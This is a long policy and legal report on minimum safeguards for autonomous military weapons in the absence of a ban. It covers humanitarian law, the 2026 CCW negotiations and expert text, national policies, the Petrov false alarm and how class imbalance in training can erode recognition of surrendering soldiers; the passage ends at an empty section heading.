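# Minimum legal safeguards for military AI in the absence of an international ban

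## What are autonomous military systems, and what law binds them already?

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, identifies, selects and engages targets without further human action. Such weapons existed before the term did. A landmine explodes under whoever steps on it, so the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law of war, classes such mines as rudimentary autonomous weapons in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, a position paper first published in October 2025. Treaties restrict mines, and most states have renounced anti-personnel mines. No treaty does the same for autonomous weapons in general, and governments meeting in Geneva have agreed only to keep working on a text for another two years, according to the Turkish outlet Anews.

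International humanitarian law (IHL), which governs conduct in armed conflict, still applies to any weapon, whatever technology it uses. But its drafters had in mind people who look at a target and decide whether to attack, and they wrote very little about what a machine should do when no one is watching the target.

### Which machines count

Under the ICRC's definition, an autonomous weapon is one that, once a human has switched it on, applies force when its sensors register something that matches a "target profile", such as the shape, radar signature or speed of a type of military vehicle. The person who activated it therefore does not know which particular object it will hit, or exactly when and where. Many warships carry such a weapon, the close-in weapon system, which is a rapid-firing gun used against incoming missiles. In its automatic mode, the gun detects, tracks and fires by itself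 while an operator watches and can break off the attack. A weapon does not need artificial intelligence to count as autonomous. Software that only steers a weapon, or only keeps tracking a target that a human has already chosen, does not make the weapon autonomous.

A decision-support system is software that proposes targets or courses of action to a human, who formally decides. Examples are Ukraine's battlefield management system DELTA and its Russian counterpart Svod, which went to front-line units after trials in late 2025. According to Dominican Republic Post's *‘Attacks will be fully autonomous’* (2026), reprinted from Al Jazeera, such a system plots the coordinates of a drone's sightings on a live map and notifies the nearest artillery unit. Both armies claim that a commander chooses among the options on the screen. Marina Miron, who researches military AI at King's College London,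 told Al Jazeera that outsiders cannot find out how far this is true, and that commanders under time pressure often do as the software suggests.

The human does much more with a remotely piloted drone. The pilot of an ordinary first-person-view (FPV) attack drone, the small quadcopter used in the war in Ukraine, steers it continuously by radio and chooses when to strike. Legally, the pilot is in much the same position as anyone else who fires a weapon. People may still control an operation that has no soldiers on the spot. President Zelenskyy announced in 2026 that ground robots and drones had taken a Russian position without infantry, but The Decoder's *Ukraine captures a Russian position using only drones and ground robots* points to a comparable operation near Lyptsi in December 2024, in which people steered the ground robots by remote control.

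Many weapons fall between these categories. VTC News' *Ukraine nâng cấp UAV AI, tự khoá mục tiêu*, a Vietnamese account of Ukraine's Bumblebee drone, describes a crew that checked a warehouse against a digital map, locked the drone on to it and flipped a switch to let the software fly the rest of the way. Near the ground the drone lost its link to the crew but still hit the warehouse wall. Because humans chose the target, the Bumblebee used this way falls outside the definition of an autonomous weapon. Yet in the last seconds the crew could not have called off the strike if a civilian had appeared.

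### How much autonomy armies use in combat

The scale of drone use in Ukraine is a poor measure of autonomy. Mykhailo Fedorov, the country's former defence minister, puts drones' share of battlefield strikes at 95% or more (Thomas, 2026, *Drones accounting for over 95% of strikes*), but that figure covers all drones, and pilots fly most of them. McAuliffe, in *Lethal algorithms*, finds no reliable count of drones with autonomous features but thinks the available reports suggest a small percentage of the millions that both sides have launched. A firm but slightly dated figure comes from 2024, when Ukraine bought 10,000 AI-enhanced drones and produced about two million drones of all kinds, which comes to half a percent.

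The kind of autonomy that has spread guides a drone through the last stretch of flight, after a human has picked the target. The Decoder summarises research by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, which found that such guidance raises the hit rate of FPV drones from 10–20% to 70–80%, so that one or two drones can achieve what would otherwise take eight or nine. The research relies on interviews with Ukrainian soldiers and manufacturers, some of whom sell the product, so the exact figures deserve some caution. The incentive to use this guidance is still clear, because a module costs $50 to $100 and a drone that steers itself keeps going when the enemy jams its radio link. Many newer systems are designed to switch towards autonomous operation when jammed, according to NDTV's *Ukraine bets on battlefield AI as the race for weapons autonomy intensifies*.

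The evidence on weapons that choose their own targets has changed quickly. CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* still called fully autonomous warfare an aspiration. But by early 2025 Russia had fielded the V2U, a drone whose onboard computer can select and attack targets after launch, according to Ukraine's analysis of the wreckage; variants from late 2025 had no communications hardware, as McAuliffe reports. In May 2026, a weapons expert at the defence publisher Janes said that Ukraine can send hundreds of Hornet drones towards a rough area over 100 miles away and let AI direct them to Russian military targets as they find them (Teslova, 2026, *Ukraine using AI-powered drones to strike Russian targets deep behind front lines*). That description does not make clear whether a person approves each target before impact.

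The best-documented case is a Russian attack on a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026, which killed three civilians. Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary of a New York Times investigation, reports that the drones had cameras but no antennas, and that none in the group of about six was transmitting. They contained Nvidia minicomputers worth a few hundred dollars. Ukrainian experts examined the unencrypted module from the drone that struck and found stored images of the terrain and code that showed which kinds of object the drone could recognise. They believe that an operator programmed the flight to the petrol station and that the drone then picked its final target, probably propane tanks. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* reports that the drone failed to get round a building and exploded nearby without reaching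 its target, and that Nvidia recognised its hardware in the New York Times's photographs.

Nearly all of this account comes from one party to the war. Reporters photographed wreckage from other drones in the campaign, but the article does not show the one that killed the three. The Times described that drone as fully autonomous, while McAuliffe calls it partially autonomous because humans chose the general area. It probably qualifies as autonomous under the definition used here, because the software chose the object to strike within that area.

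Fedorov says Ukraine is testing drones in Crimea that select targets independently, and Meduza knew of no reported deaths from them. A fair estimate for 2025 and 2026 is that machine guidance is common, that a small and uncounted number of weapons choose their own targets, and that outsiders cannot reliably tell the two apart after a strike.

A drone without an antenna over a city meets none of the conditions of the older practice that the ICRC describes. Armies have typically used autonomous weapons against missiles, radars and warships, mostly where no civilians are present. Many of these weapons stay fixed in place, and an operator supervises almost all of them in real time.

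### The rules that already apply

The central text is Additional Protocol I of 1977, a supplement to the Geneva Conventions. Four of its rules matter most for what follows.

The first rule is distinction. Article 48 requires the parties to a conflict to distinguish at all times between civilians and combatants, and between civilian objects and military objectives, and to direct their operations only against military objectives. Article 51 forbids attacks on civilians, who lose their protection only for as long as they take a direct part in the fighting. It also forbids indiscriminate attacks, such as those that the attacker does not or cannot aim at a specific military objective. An object counts as a military objective only if it makes an effective contribution to military action and destroying it offers a definite advantage in the circumstances at the time. Under this test, a tank is almost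 always a military objective, and a hotel becomes one while troops are sleeping in it.

The rule of proportionality, also in Article 51, prohibits an attack on a lawful target if the attacker expects it to cause civilian harm that is excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage they anticipate. Attackers must make this judgment beforehand and account for foreseeable indirect harm, such as the harm to a district's residents when a strike damages their water or power supply. The rule doesn't specify how much civilian harm a given military advantage can justify.

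Article 57 adds precautions in attack. Attackers must do everything feasible to verify the target, choose means and methods that minimize civilian harm, and give warning where circumstances permit. They must also cancel an attack, or stop one already under way, if it becomes clear that the target is not a military objective or that the civilian harm would be excessive. This duty continues after the order is given, for as long as anyone can still intervene.

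The last rule protects people who are hors de combat, or "out of the fight", through surrender, capture, wounds or sickness. Article 41 forbids attacks on them as long as they commit no hostile act and do not try to escape. It covers anyone the attacker recognises, or in the circumstances should recognise, as hors de combat. The "should recognise" test is hard to apply to a weapon that works unobserved, because it depends on somebody being in a position to recognise them. Article 40 forbids fighting on the basis that there shall be no survivors, and the ICRC argues that autonomous weapons unable to spare the wounded and the surrendering could breach it, especially in swarms.

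Russia and Ukraine are parties to the Protocol, but the United States, Israel and India are not. All four rules still bind states outside the treaty as customary law, which forms through general state practice followed out of a sense of legal duty. The ICRC's study of customary law lists distinction as Rules 1 and 7, proportionality as Rule 14, precautions as Rules 15 to 21, and the protection of people hors de combat as Rule 47. Common Article 3 of the Geneva Conventions also protects people hors de combat in civil wars. States disagree over details of the rules, and several, including the United States, want to measure military advantage across an attack as a whole, which can make a single strike easier to justify.

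Customary law also prohibits weapons that are indiscriminate by nature, and the ICRC interprets this as banning some autonomous weapons outright. If users cannot understand, predict or explain what a system will do, they cannot direct it at a specific objective, so its use is indiscriminate. A system that keeps learning after activation is the obvious candidate for prohibition. A weapons review, the legal examination of a new weapon under Article 36 of the Protocol, should stop such a system before it is deployed.

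### Why these rules are hard to hand to a machine

The existing rules on attacks place duties on people. Article 57, for example, binds "those who plan or decide upon an attack". The ICRC concludes that software may carry out technical tasks, but that a human must determine whether an attack is lawful and answer for the result. With an autonomous weapon, the last chance to make that determination is at activation. The ICRC therefore holds that each attack begins then, and that the user must be satisfied in advance of the lawfulness of every strike the weapon might make, across the whole area and for the whole time it is active. Not everyone agrees about when an attack begins, but if it began only when the sensors found a target, no human would be assessing it at that point.

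Suppose a commander releases a drone at ten o'clock to spend two hours hunting for the pickup trucks that enemy soldiers have been using. At ten, the commander must be confident that any truck the drone finds before noon will be a lawful target. But a truck that carries soldiers at half past ten may carry a fleeing family at eleven, and it will look the same to the sensors. The propane tanks in Zaporizhzhia raise a similar difficulty, because a tank's profile doesn't show whether the station serves an army or private cars.

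A person's legal status can change faster than a truck's. A soldier can go from lawful target to protected person within seconds, by being hit or deciding to surrender, and the law prescribes no single gesture for surrender. Belgium and France read a white flag as surrender, whereas the United States and Canada read it as a wish to talk. A man putting down his rifle to surrender may produce much the same sensor data as a man about to shoulder it. Civilians' protection can also be hard to judge. A civilian who steals weapons from a base to sell them remains protected, but loses that protection, at least during the act, if the theft is for the enemy. For these reasons, the ICRC finds it difficult to imagine realistic combat in which autonomous weapons could target people without a significant risk of violations.

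Artillery also involves delay, since a gun crew fires at things it cannot see and a shell takes time to land. Autonomous weapons differ only in degree, but the difference is large, because the gun crew has chosen a place and a moment and can ask what is there now. The claim that machines cannot read context is easier to challenge, because it is partly about current technology. According to The Decoder, the range of Ukrainian target recognition has grown from 300 metres to an average of one kilometre in combat, and its models can pick out tanks, vehicles and infantry. Recognising that a soldier has given up is much harder than recognising that he is an infantryman, but software may eventually manage it. The argument about responsibility would still hold, because even a perfect classifier could not answer to anyone for having weighed civilian lives against the value of destroying a bridge.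 The ICRC concedes that states differ over which limits on autonomous weapons follow from existing law, and it gives this as one reason for wanting a new treaty.

Soldiers are already surrendering to machines. Zelenskyy said that Ukrainian robots and drones took a position whose Russian soldiers surrendered with no Ukrainian infantry present. A pilot watching the video feed can see raised hands and hold fire. Without a pilot, the system must recognize the surrender and hold fire itself, and its hit rate does not measure whether it can. This is an example of a rare high-stakes judgment, a decision that seldom arises in operation but causes grave or irreversible harm if made wrongly.

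Three restraints on decisions of this kind could bind states while no ban exists. A scenario coverage requirement would oblige a state to show, before fielding a system, how the system performs in each of a list of situations, including rare ones such as surrender. A doubt protocol would set in advance what the system does when its confidence is too low or its surroundings differ from those in its tests. A mandatory hand-off would require the system to pass a decision to a human under specified conditions, with a set default if no human responds. These names are descriptive, and no treaty uses them.

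## What have states agreed in place of a ban?

On 21 November 2026, the 128 members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) agreed in Geneva to spend two years working out an instrument on autonomous weapons. They left open whether it will be legally binding. The CCW is a 1980 framework treaty to which members add protocols, each banning or restricting one kind of weapon. Supporters of a treaty on autonomous weapons had hoped that this meeting, the Seventh Review Conference, would authorize negotiations on the next protocol.

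Until that work produces a result, governments have several General Assembly resolutions, a political declaration, their own national policies and a set of "elements" that a group of experts approved in September 2026. None of these adds a rule to international law, though some contain rough versions of the restraints that a legal minimum might need.

### The mandate of November 2026

According to A News, under the mandate the expert group is to develop an instrument and recommend its legal nature, including whether it should become a binding protocol. Much of the disagreement was over whether the mandate should say "negotiate" or "develop". The conference settled on "develop" because some delegations would not accept "negotiate", according to Yeni Şafak, which cites the Swiss broadcaster RTS.

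Most governments wanted more than this. On 29 October, 163 states voted in the First Committee, the General Assembly's disarmament committee, for a resolution that called on the CCW to "advance to negotiations on an instrument on lethal autonomous weapons systems". Five voted against (the United States, Russia, Israel, Belarus and North Korea) and nine abstained (Løvold, 2026, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*). Peru's ambassador, Elmer Schialer, had just proposed fifteen negotiating days in each of the next two years and a draft protocol by 2028. Seven countries from different regions wanted a draft within one year. In August, Stop Killer Robots (2026), a coalition of campaign groups, counted over 70 states ready to negotiate on the basis of the experts' text. Of these, 66 were parties to the CCW, just over half the membership.

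But the CCW works by consensus, so a single member can block the rest. The United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, an automatic transcript of a preparatory meeting in September, records the reluctant states' objections. Russia held that IHL already fully covers these weapons and that nobody had made a convincing case for further restrictions. It also expected the weapons to reduce harm in war, and wanted each state to decide what form human control should take. India warned against stigmatising the technology or hampering legitimate research, and asked for more time to deliberate.

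The United States made the more practical argument that the experts had not had time to agree how existing rules apply to these weapons or when a modified system needs a new review. It proposed a multi-year mandate with technical subgroups. The argument has some merit, since France named several of the same gaps even though it was willing to negotiate. But negotiators could have filled the gaps while negotiating, and Austria replied that another round of discussion would settle none of them. Panama suggested that five meeting days would be enough if the next mandate only repeated the last one.

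Things got worse in November, when Russian objections to the rules of procedure forced the conference to cancel some formal meetings and delegates spent the last night on a handful of words, according to Head Topics' *UN states agree to develop rules on lethal autonomous weapons*. Rain Liivoja, who directs a law and security institute, called the result a decision that nobody wanted but everyone could grudgingly live with. A binding instrument remains possible, as the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, stressed. But the members of the CCW, which last adopted a protocol in 2003, still have to agree on one, and the states that refused the word "negotiate" will have the same veto in 2028.

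### The experts' text

This new work will build on a text from the CCW's Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapon systems (GGE on LAWS), which met for 30 days between 2024 and 2026. Its chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, kept a "rolling text" that he revised after each round. GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the draft of 18 December 2025, shows the full structure. The group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026, and UNODA (2026), the UN disarmament office's page, lists a further rolling text, a draft report and a revised draft report in between. The December wording therefore differs from the agreed wording, and some of the differences are large.

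The strength of a clause depends on its verb. In the December draft, "it is prohibited" introduces bans that IHL already contains, such as the ban on attacking civilians. "Must" generally signals a duty that states already have. "Should" introduces a recommendation, which a state can ignore without breaking any law. The draft also contained "shall", which some delegations refused because it is the usual verb of treaties. The document is a report to a conference, so it could not create an obligation whichever verb it used.

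The opening part characterises the weapon as a combination of weapons and technology that can identify, select and engage a target without an operator intervening in those tasks. A system still counts if a person set the target's parameters beforehand, and it need not kill anyone, despite the word "lethal". Hours before the adoption, in den Bosch said for the record that the test is what a system "is capable of", according to the United Nations transcript of 4 September. He added that the group had considered but not adopted proposals about a weapon's primary function or its designers' purpose. So a manufacturer cannot take a drone out of the category by calling it remotely piloted if its software can also choose targets.

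A less clear sentence in the same paragraph mentions a "specific group of targets". According to in den Bosch, this means a grouping that the people behind the attack have determined themselves, such as a particular formation. A weapon launched at that formation apparently falls outside the characterisation, even if software picks which vehicle it hits, while a weapon launched to find any tank in an area falls inside it.

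The December draft first restates general law, then prohibits the use of autonomous weapons that are inherently indiscriminate, cause unnecessary suffering or cannot comply with IHL for some other reason. It also prohibits the use of autonomous weapons whose effects the user cannot anticipate and limit as the law requires in the circumstances.

The draft also included a duty not to manufacture, acquire or transfer systems that cannot comply, with an exception for training and countermeasures. Acheson (2026), in *GGE Informal Consultations Show Cautious Optimism and Remaining Concerns*, reports that some observers considered the exception a loophole. On 3 September, Robert in den Bosch cut the whole paragraph. According to a transcript of that day's meeting, the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), he said that some delegations could not accept "shall",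 while "should" might weaken duties that already exist. Austria and Brazil regretted the cut. The cut leaves little in the text to restrain a state that builds or exports such a weapon but does not use it.

### The dispute over human control

The December draft said that "context-appropriate human judgement and control", the phrase for which the Geneva talks had become known, was needed to keep the use and effects of these weapons lawful. By September the phrase had become "control and human judgment". Delegations argued at length over the change. According to the United Nations transcript of that debate, Israel welcomed the new order because it felt the old one suggested continuous human control over a running weapon. In Israel's view, people can also exercise judgment when they design a system, plan a mission and decide to activate the weapon.

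The ICRC partly agreed, saying that IHL does not necessarily require people to control the weapon directly but does require them to control its effects in each attack. Singapore objected to a proposal under which people would keep the capacity to act on their judgment throughout the system's operation. An air-defence system may have only seconds to respond, too few for a person to intervene usefully. This argument is good for air defence but poor for a drone that hunts for trucks for two hours, and a general text has to cover both.

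Under the heading of human control, the December draft recommended five measures:

- a responsible chain of command, in which a human assesses the legal obligations
- limits on the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of engagements
- a bar on significant changes to the mission parameters by the system itself without human intervention
- timely deactivation, "and/or" a mechanism by which the weapon destroys or disables itself
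- a defined perimeter, and use against military objects only

All of these measures were listed under "should", and delegations disagreed about whether they were optional. Bangladesh complained that phrases such as "can limit" risked turning essential safeguards into options. Canada did not regard the measures as existing or cumulative obligations. The ICRC insisted that all of them were required and said the wording was already mild, since two of them required only that a user *can* do something. It also wanted to restore the limit on the number of engagements, which had been dropped from the September draft. In a working paper, the ICRC (2026) went further and recommended a ban on autonomous weapons that target people directly, and it was still urging this ban in November.

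At least one of the five measures seems to have disappeared at the very end. On the afternoon of 4 September, Türkiye still referred to a paragraph on mission parameters. A week later, France listed limits on a system's changes to its own mission parameters among the missing elements. Austria complained that a few delegations had brought fundamental changes at the last minute, and this was probably one of them. The loss matters because a commander's approval of a two-hour search of one valley does not limit the search if the software can extend it to the next valley.

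### Reviews and responsibility

The December draft also used "should" for weapons reviews, although Article 36 of Additional Protocol I already obliges its parties to carry them out. Acheson reports that observers objected in January and argued that reviews, testing and training ought to be obligations. Stop Killer Robots' *Box IV* (2026), a statement to the March session, called for the whole text to become a binding instrument. The wording on reviews was later strengthened, and Türkiye's September statement lists the paragraph on legal reviews among those that contain "must".

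The December draft also recommended reviewing any modification that significantly affects how a weapon identifies, selects and engages targets, but this was later dropped. France listed it among the missing elements, and the United States said the group had run out of time on the issue. The omission would be minor for a gun, but software changes with every update, so an army that reviewed a drone's target recognition in spring may be using a different model by autumn.

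The last part of the draft dealt with responsibility, which states and individuals cannot transfer to machines. It included training for personnel, interfaces that operators can understand, and internal mechanisms to investigate incidents. France said after the adoption that the experts still had to work out how accountability would function in practice.

### How near the text comes to the three restraints

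The provision on testing comes closest to a scenario coverage requirement. Under the December draft, states should ensure that those responsible understand weapons' capabilities, limitations and effects in different circumstances, and should test the weapons for this purpose with "realistic simulations of their use in operational environments". The draft did not list the circumstances or set a performance standard, so a state could follow it faithfully without ever testing whether a weapon recognises a surrender.

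By September, delegations were disputing even this modest wording. According to another United Nations transcript, one delegation asked for a reference to realistic simulations because tests must reflect the unpredictability of real combat. In den Bosch also softened the aim, saying that states would ensure that something can be understood, since nobody can guarantee that a person understands it. France listed the technical characteristics of tests among the unresolved issues.

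Throughout the final session in Geneva, the UN's disarmament research institute held breakfast workshops in which delegates worked through realistic combat situations and the legal questions they raise. So diplomats already have a collection of scenarios that could be legally difficult, but they have not agreed that weapons should be tested on them.

Two of the recommended measures resemble parts of a mandatory hand-off. The first is the legal assessment by a human, but the draft did not say when it should take place, so a commander could complete it before launch. The second is timely deactivation, which lets a person stop the weapon but depends on that person noticing a problem, and the draft did not require the weapon to alert anyone. Because of the "and/or" in the clause, a state could also fit a self-destruct timer instead of relying on a human. A drone without an antenna, like those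 that Russia sent to Zaporizhzhia, could then satisfy the clause.

The doubt protocol has no counterpart in the December draft. The ban on weapons whose effects the user cannot anticipate addresses only a person's doubt before the attack. The draft has no rule for what a weapon already in the air should do if its classifier cannot determine whether a target is a rifleman or a man with his hands half raised. None of the delegations' accounts of the September text mentions such a rule either. The group may have overlooked this because it spent its time on what humans must do and assumed that the machine's behaviour would follow from that.

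### "No new legal standard"

Shortly before the adoption, Türkiye stated for the record that it would join the consensus on the understanding that the elements create no new obligations, that "must" reflects only duties a state already has, and that the references to control and human judgment set no standard beyond existing IHL. Türkiye, which is not a party to Additional Protocol I, added that it did not accept these formulations as settled customary law. It also said the group's work should not become a step towards a binding instrument.

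Supporters of a treaty said similar things about the text's status. Portugal told the group that it was not codifying or developing law, France reminded colleagues that the text was not a treaty, and Panama later called the elements non-binding. The ICRC also said that control over a weapon's effects was not a new standard. But it reasons that if the measures follow from existing law, states must already take them, while Türkiye reasons that if they only describe existing law, each state's obligations are unchanged, and a state outside the Protocol has fewer.

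States could reach consensus because the text allows both readings, but this also limits its use as a legal minimum. A court or a military lawyer could cite it as evidence of how 128 states interpret their duties, and the opposing side could cite Türkiye's statement in reply.

### Resolutions and declarations

The General Assembly decides by majority, so it can act when the CCW cannot, but its resolutions on this subject are recommendations. It adopted its first resolution on autonomous weapons, 78/241, in December 2023, by 152 votes to 4 with 11 abstentions. Resolution 79/62 followed a year later, by 166 votes to 3 (Russia, Belarus and North Korea) with 15 abstentions. It led to consultations in New York, where the chair of the Geneva group gave a briefing (in den Bosch, in *IC LAWS UNGA Resolution 79/62*). By October 2026 Israel and the United States, the world's largest military spender,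 had joined the opponents, though support for the resolutions remained very broad.

In February 2023, the United States launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, a voluntary alternative to a ban. More than fifty states had endorsed it by the end of 2024, though not Russia, China or India. The declaration covers military AI in general, including decision-support systems. Endorsing states say they should test systems rigorously within well-defined uses, have senior officials oversee high-consequence applications, and train personnel to resist automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking.

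One of its measures is closer to a doubt protocol than anything in the December draft. Under this measure, states should be able to detect and avoid unintended consequences and to respond, for example by disengaging or deactivating a system that shows unintended behaviour. The trigger for responding is still unintended behaviour rather than uncertainty. A drone that mistakes a surrendering soldier for a fighter, and attacks him as its designers intended it to attack fighters, may show no unusual behaviour.

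### National policy

National rules can be more specific because a government can write them without anyone else's consent. But they bind only its own forces, and it can change them.

In a July 2022 working paper for the Geneva group, China proposed a legal instrument to prohibit "unacceptable" autonomous weapons but not "acceptable" ones, which humans can suspend or stop at any time. An unacceptable weapon is lethal, works without human intervention throughout its mission, cannot be stopped once it has started, strikes indiscriminately, and can learn on its own in ways that exceed human expectations. If a weapon has to meet all of these conditions, the ban would cover few weapons that an army would want to build. Britain's defence ministry took a broader position in June 2022, opposing weapons that operate without meaningful and context-appropriate human involvement, but it did not specify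 how much involvement that is.

The United States has the most detailed public policy. The Department of Defense issued Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, in 2012 and reissued it in January 2023. The directive's central rule is that autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons must be designed to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not define "appropriate", require a person to approve each target, or ban any type of weapon.

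Its less famous provisions matter more here. Testing must give sufficient confidence that a weapon will function as anticipated in realistic environments, against adversaries who adapt and take countermeasures. A weapon must also complete its engagements within the time, area and other limits its commander intended. If it cannot, it must end the engagement or obtain further input from an operator before continuing. This requirement is a primitive form of both a doubt protocol and a hand-off. But it applies when the weapon is about to exceed its limits, and a weapon can misinterpret its sensor data while staying well within them.

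Senior review is the directive's main check. The under secretary for policy, another under secretary and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development begins and again before it is fielded. Some systems are exempt, including supervised defences that protect crewed ships and bases from sudden or massed attack. The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the senior review for urgent military need, but cannot waive the legal review.

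The department can amend or cancel the directive on its own, and Congress has required only that it give notice of changes. The 2023 text is therefore good evidence of what a major military power was willing to require of itself, but weaker evidence of what its forces must do at the end of 2026. The waiver deserves as much attention as the rules, because a department at war is likely to find an urgent need when it has had the least time to test.

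## How can a system lose the rare judgments that matter most?

An army can end up with a drone that kills surrendering soldiers without anyone deciding to build one. The army only has to choose the more accurate of two systems and then keep improving it using records of past operations.

The law treats the loss of a judgment according to whether the restraint was compulsory, depended on the attacker's evaluation of the facts, or was entirely optional.

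### What the law commands, leaves open and permits

Article 41 requires attackers to spare anyone who surrenders, so clear cases have a right answer, which engineers can label and testers can count. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction*, a journal article of December 2025, emphasises this. Under the treaty, a soldier must clearly express the intention to surrender, and the attacker does not have to guess at hidden intentions. Laying down a weapon and raising both hands are visible patterns, and the article claims that machines can recognise them reliably and that some existing weapons already do.

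That is plausible for a man who stands in the open with his hands up, less so for a white flag, which armies interpret differently, and not at all for an unconscious soldier, who makes no gesture. The article replies that the duty depends on what the attacker can know. Under the "Rendulic rule", which comes from a war crimes trial after the Second World War, commanders are judged only on how they assessed the information reasonably available to them. An infantryman clearing a trench can hear screams and look at the man in front of him, so his duty is stricter than a helicopter crew's.

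Applied to software, this would let a manufacturer reduce the duty by fitting a worse camera, though the word "reasonably" gives a lawyer some grounds to object. The article also accepts that attackers who cannot recognise incapacity may attack only enemies who are clearly not incapacitated. That limit would be hard for a drone that hunts infantry to meet whenever a soldier lies still in a ditch.

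Proportionality has no such answer key. Software may be able to estimate how many people are in a building, but conscientious commanders disagree about how much harm to those people an attack on the target would justify. If engineers train the software on past approvals, it will learn roughly what commanders tended to approve, including strikes they should have refused. The hard cases are the close ones, which probably make up a small share of the record.

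Other acts of restraint are optional. In *Programmed to Obey*, the law professors Shany and Shereshevsky (2025) retell a story by George Orwell, who fought for the Spanish Republic in the civil war. An enemy soldier jumped out of a trench and ran along the top in full view, half dressed and holding up his trousers with both hands. Orwell conceded that he was a poor shot and that the man was a hundred yards away, but he said he didn't shoot partly because of the trousers. He wrote that a man holding up his trousers "isn't a 'Fascist'" but visibly a fellow creature.

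The philosopher Michael Walzer collected this story and others like it in *Just and Unjust Wars*, in a passage about "naked soldiers". Five men held fire on enemies who were bathing, smoking or enjoying the sun, all of whom they could lawfully have killed. Five anecdotes cannot show how often soldiers do this, and those who fired had less reason to write about it. But the stories reveal a gap in any test based only on the law, which would record Orwell's restraint as a missed target. Testers can count the times a machine fires on someone who is surrendering, but under such a test they would record no failure if it shot the man with the trousers.

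### Petrov and the five missiles

Disbelieving an alarm can also be a judgment that no rule requires. The best-known example is Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet lieutenant colonel. He was on duty at the command centre for early-warning satellites on the night of 26 September 1983 when the computers reported a missile launch from the United States, then four more. According to the BBC's *Stanislav Petrov* (2013), the system rated the alert's reliability as "highest", and the protocol required the duty officer to base his decision on the computer readouts. The crew checked the equipment and software and found no fault. Petrov nevertheless telephoned headquarters and reported a false alarm. He later put his chances of being right at 50-50. He knew he was right only after twenty-three minutes had passed without an explosion.

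Petrov's reasons for doubting the alert matter more here than his nerve. *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents* (Podvig, 2025) lists several: a surprise attack seemed unlikely even in that tense autumn, a real one would have involved far more missiles, and the satellite system was less than a year into formal service and known for false alarms. The visual picture from the satellites did not confirm a launch. Ground radar had found nothing either, according to Russia Matters' *In the Thick of It*. "When people start a war, they don't start it with only five missiles," Petrov told the Washington Post, as quoted in The Week's *Stanislav Petrov ‘the man who saved the world’ dies in Russia*. The clarity of the alert also made him suspicious, because it had to pass 28 or 29 checks and he doubted that this was possible under the circumstances.

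The algorithm had misread sunlight reflected off cloud tops. Programmers later rewrote the software to filter out such reflections, and more examples of sunlit cloud might have prevented the error. But no amount of satellite data would have included what Petrov knew about how wars begin and how far people trusted the system. A system can therefore lack a judgment because its inputs lack the information that judgment requires. A rule that stopped the machine when its confidence was low would not have helped that night, because its confidence was at the maximum.

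The Soviet Union probably would not have launched its missiles whatever Petrov did, despite the popular story that he saved the world. The alarm apparently went up the chain of command automatically, and the Russian Nuclear Forces Project (2022) counts at least three layers of assessment above his command centre. Soviet procedure was also to wait for nuclear explosions on Soviet soil before launching, so the leadership would at most have responded to a false alarm with a preliminary command that made a later launch order possible. The system could tolerate a bad algorithm because there were people above it and a policy that gave them time, while a drone in the last seconds of its flight has neither safeguard.

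Petrov thought it was luck that he was there. He was the only officer on his team with a civilian education, and he believed that his colleagues, who had been trained to give and obey orders, would have reported the alarm as real. The satellites' designers were proud that computers rather than people made the assessment.

### Why accuracy favours the worse system

Suppose an army is choosing between two software systems for a loitering drone, which circles over an area and attacks targets it recognises. In 10,000 engagements, the drone encounters 10 people who are surrendering and 9,990 lawful targets. System A never recognises a surrender, so it attacks every time. System B spares 9 of the 10 people surrendering, but wrongly holds fire on 1% of the lawful targets.

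| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Surrendering people attacked | 10 | 1 |
| Lawful attacks missed | 0 | about 100 |
| All errors | 10 | about 101 |
| Accuracy | 99.9% | about 99% |

A is more accurate, with about a tenth of B's errors. But accuracy counts attacking a man with his hands up and missing a truck as one error each. To prefer B, the army has to give the first error more weight. If attacking a surrendering person counts *w* times as much as missing a lawful attack, A's weighted total is 10*w* and B's is *w* + 100. B is better when 9*w* is greater than 100, or when *w* is more than about 11.

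Many people would accept a weight of 11 without much thought. A platoon under fire might not, because a missed attack can leave an enemy still able to shoot. If more than about one in eleven missed attacks led to a death on the platoon's side, a simple count of deaths would favour A. But the law does not permit that calculation, because it forbids attacking someone who has clearly surrendered, however useful the attack might be. Missing a lawful attack is not in itself a violation.

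The required weight also depends on how rare surrenders are. With one surrender in 100,000 engagements, B is better only if *w* is above roughly 1,100. If surrenders make up more than about 1.1% of engagements, as they might when an opposing army is collapsing, B is better even on plain accuracy. The better program can therefore differ from one front to another, and the army may have made its choice months earlier using data from somewhere else.

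Training favours A for the same reason. Engineers show the software labelled images, calculate a penalty for each wrong or uncertain answer, and adjust the software to reduce the average penalty. If one image in a thousand shows a surrender, surrenders contribute about a thousandth of the average at the start, so the software can greatly reduce the penalty by learning to always attack. Later in training, the software has learned the ordinary cases, and surrenders account for much of the remaining error. But a large network can then memorise the few surrenders in its training images, which reduces the penalty without teaching it to recognise surrender in snow or from behind. Engineers can also mistake the remaining errors for noise, because if the people who label the images make one mistake in a thousand, there are as many wrong labels as surrenders.

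Experiments show that scarcity does damage and that engineers can repair much of it. *A systematic study of the class imbalance problem in convolutional neural networks* (Buda, Maki and Mazurowski, 2018) reports what happened when some categories were made artificially scarce in three standard sets of images. Image classifiers trained on these sets performed worse, and in almost all cases the best remedy was to repeat the scarce images until every category was equally common. This is easy to do, but it works only for categories that somebody has thought of listing, such as raised hands, and nobody would have prepared a category for men holding up their trousers.

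### How the cautious version disappears

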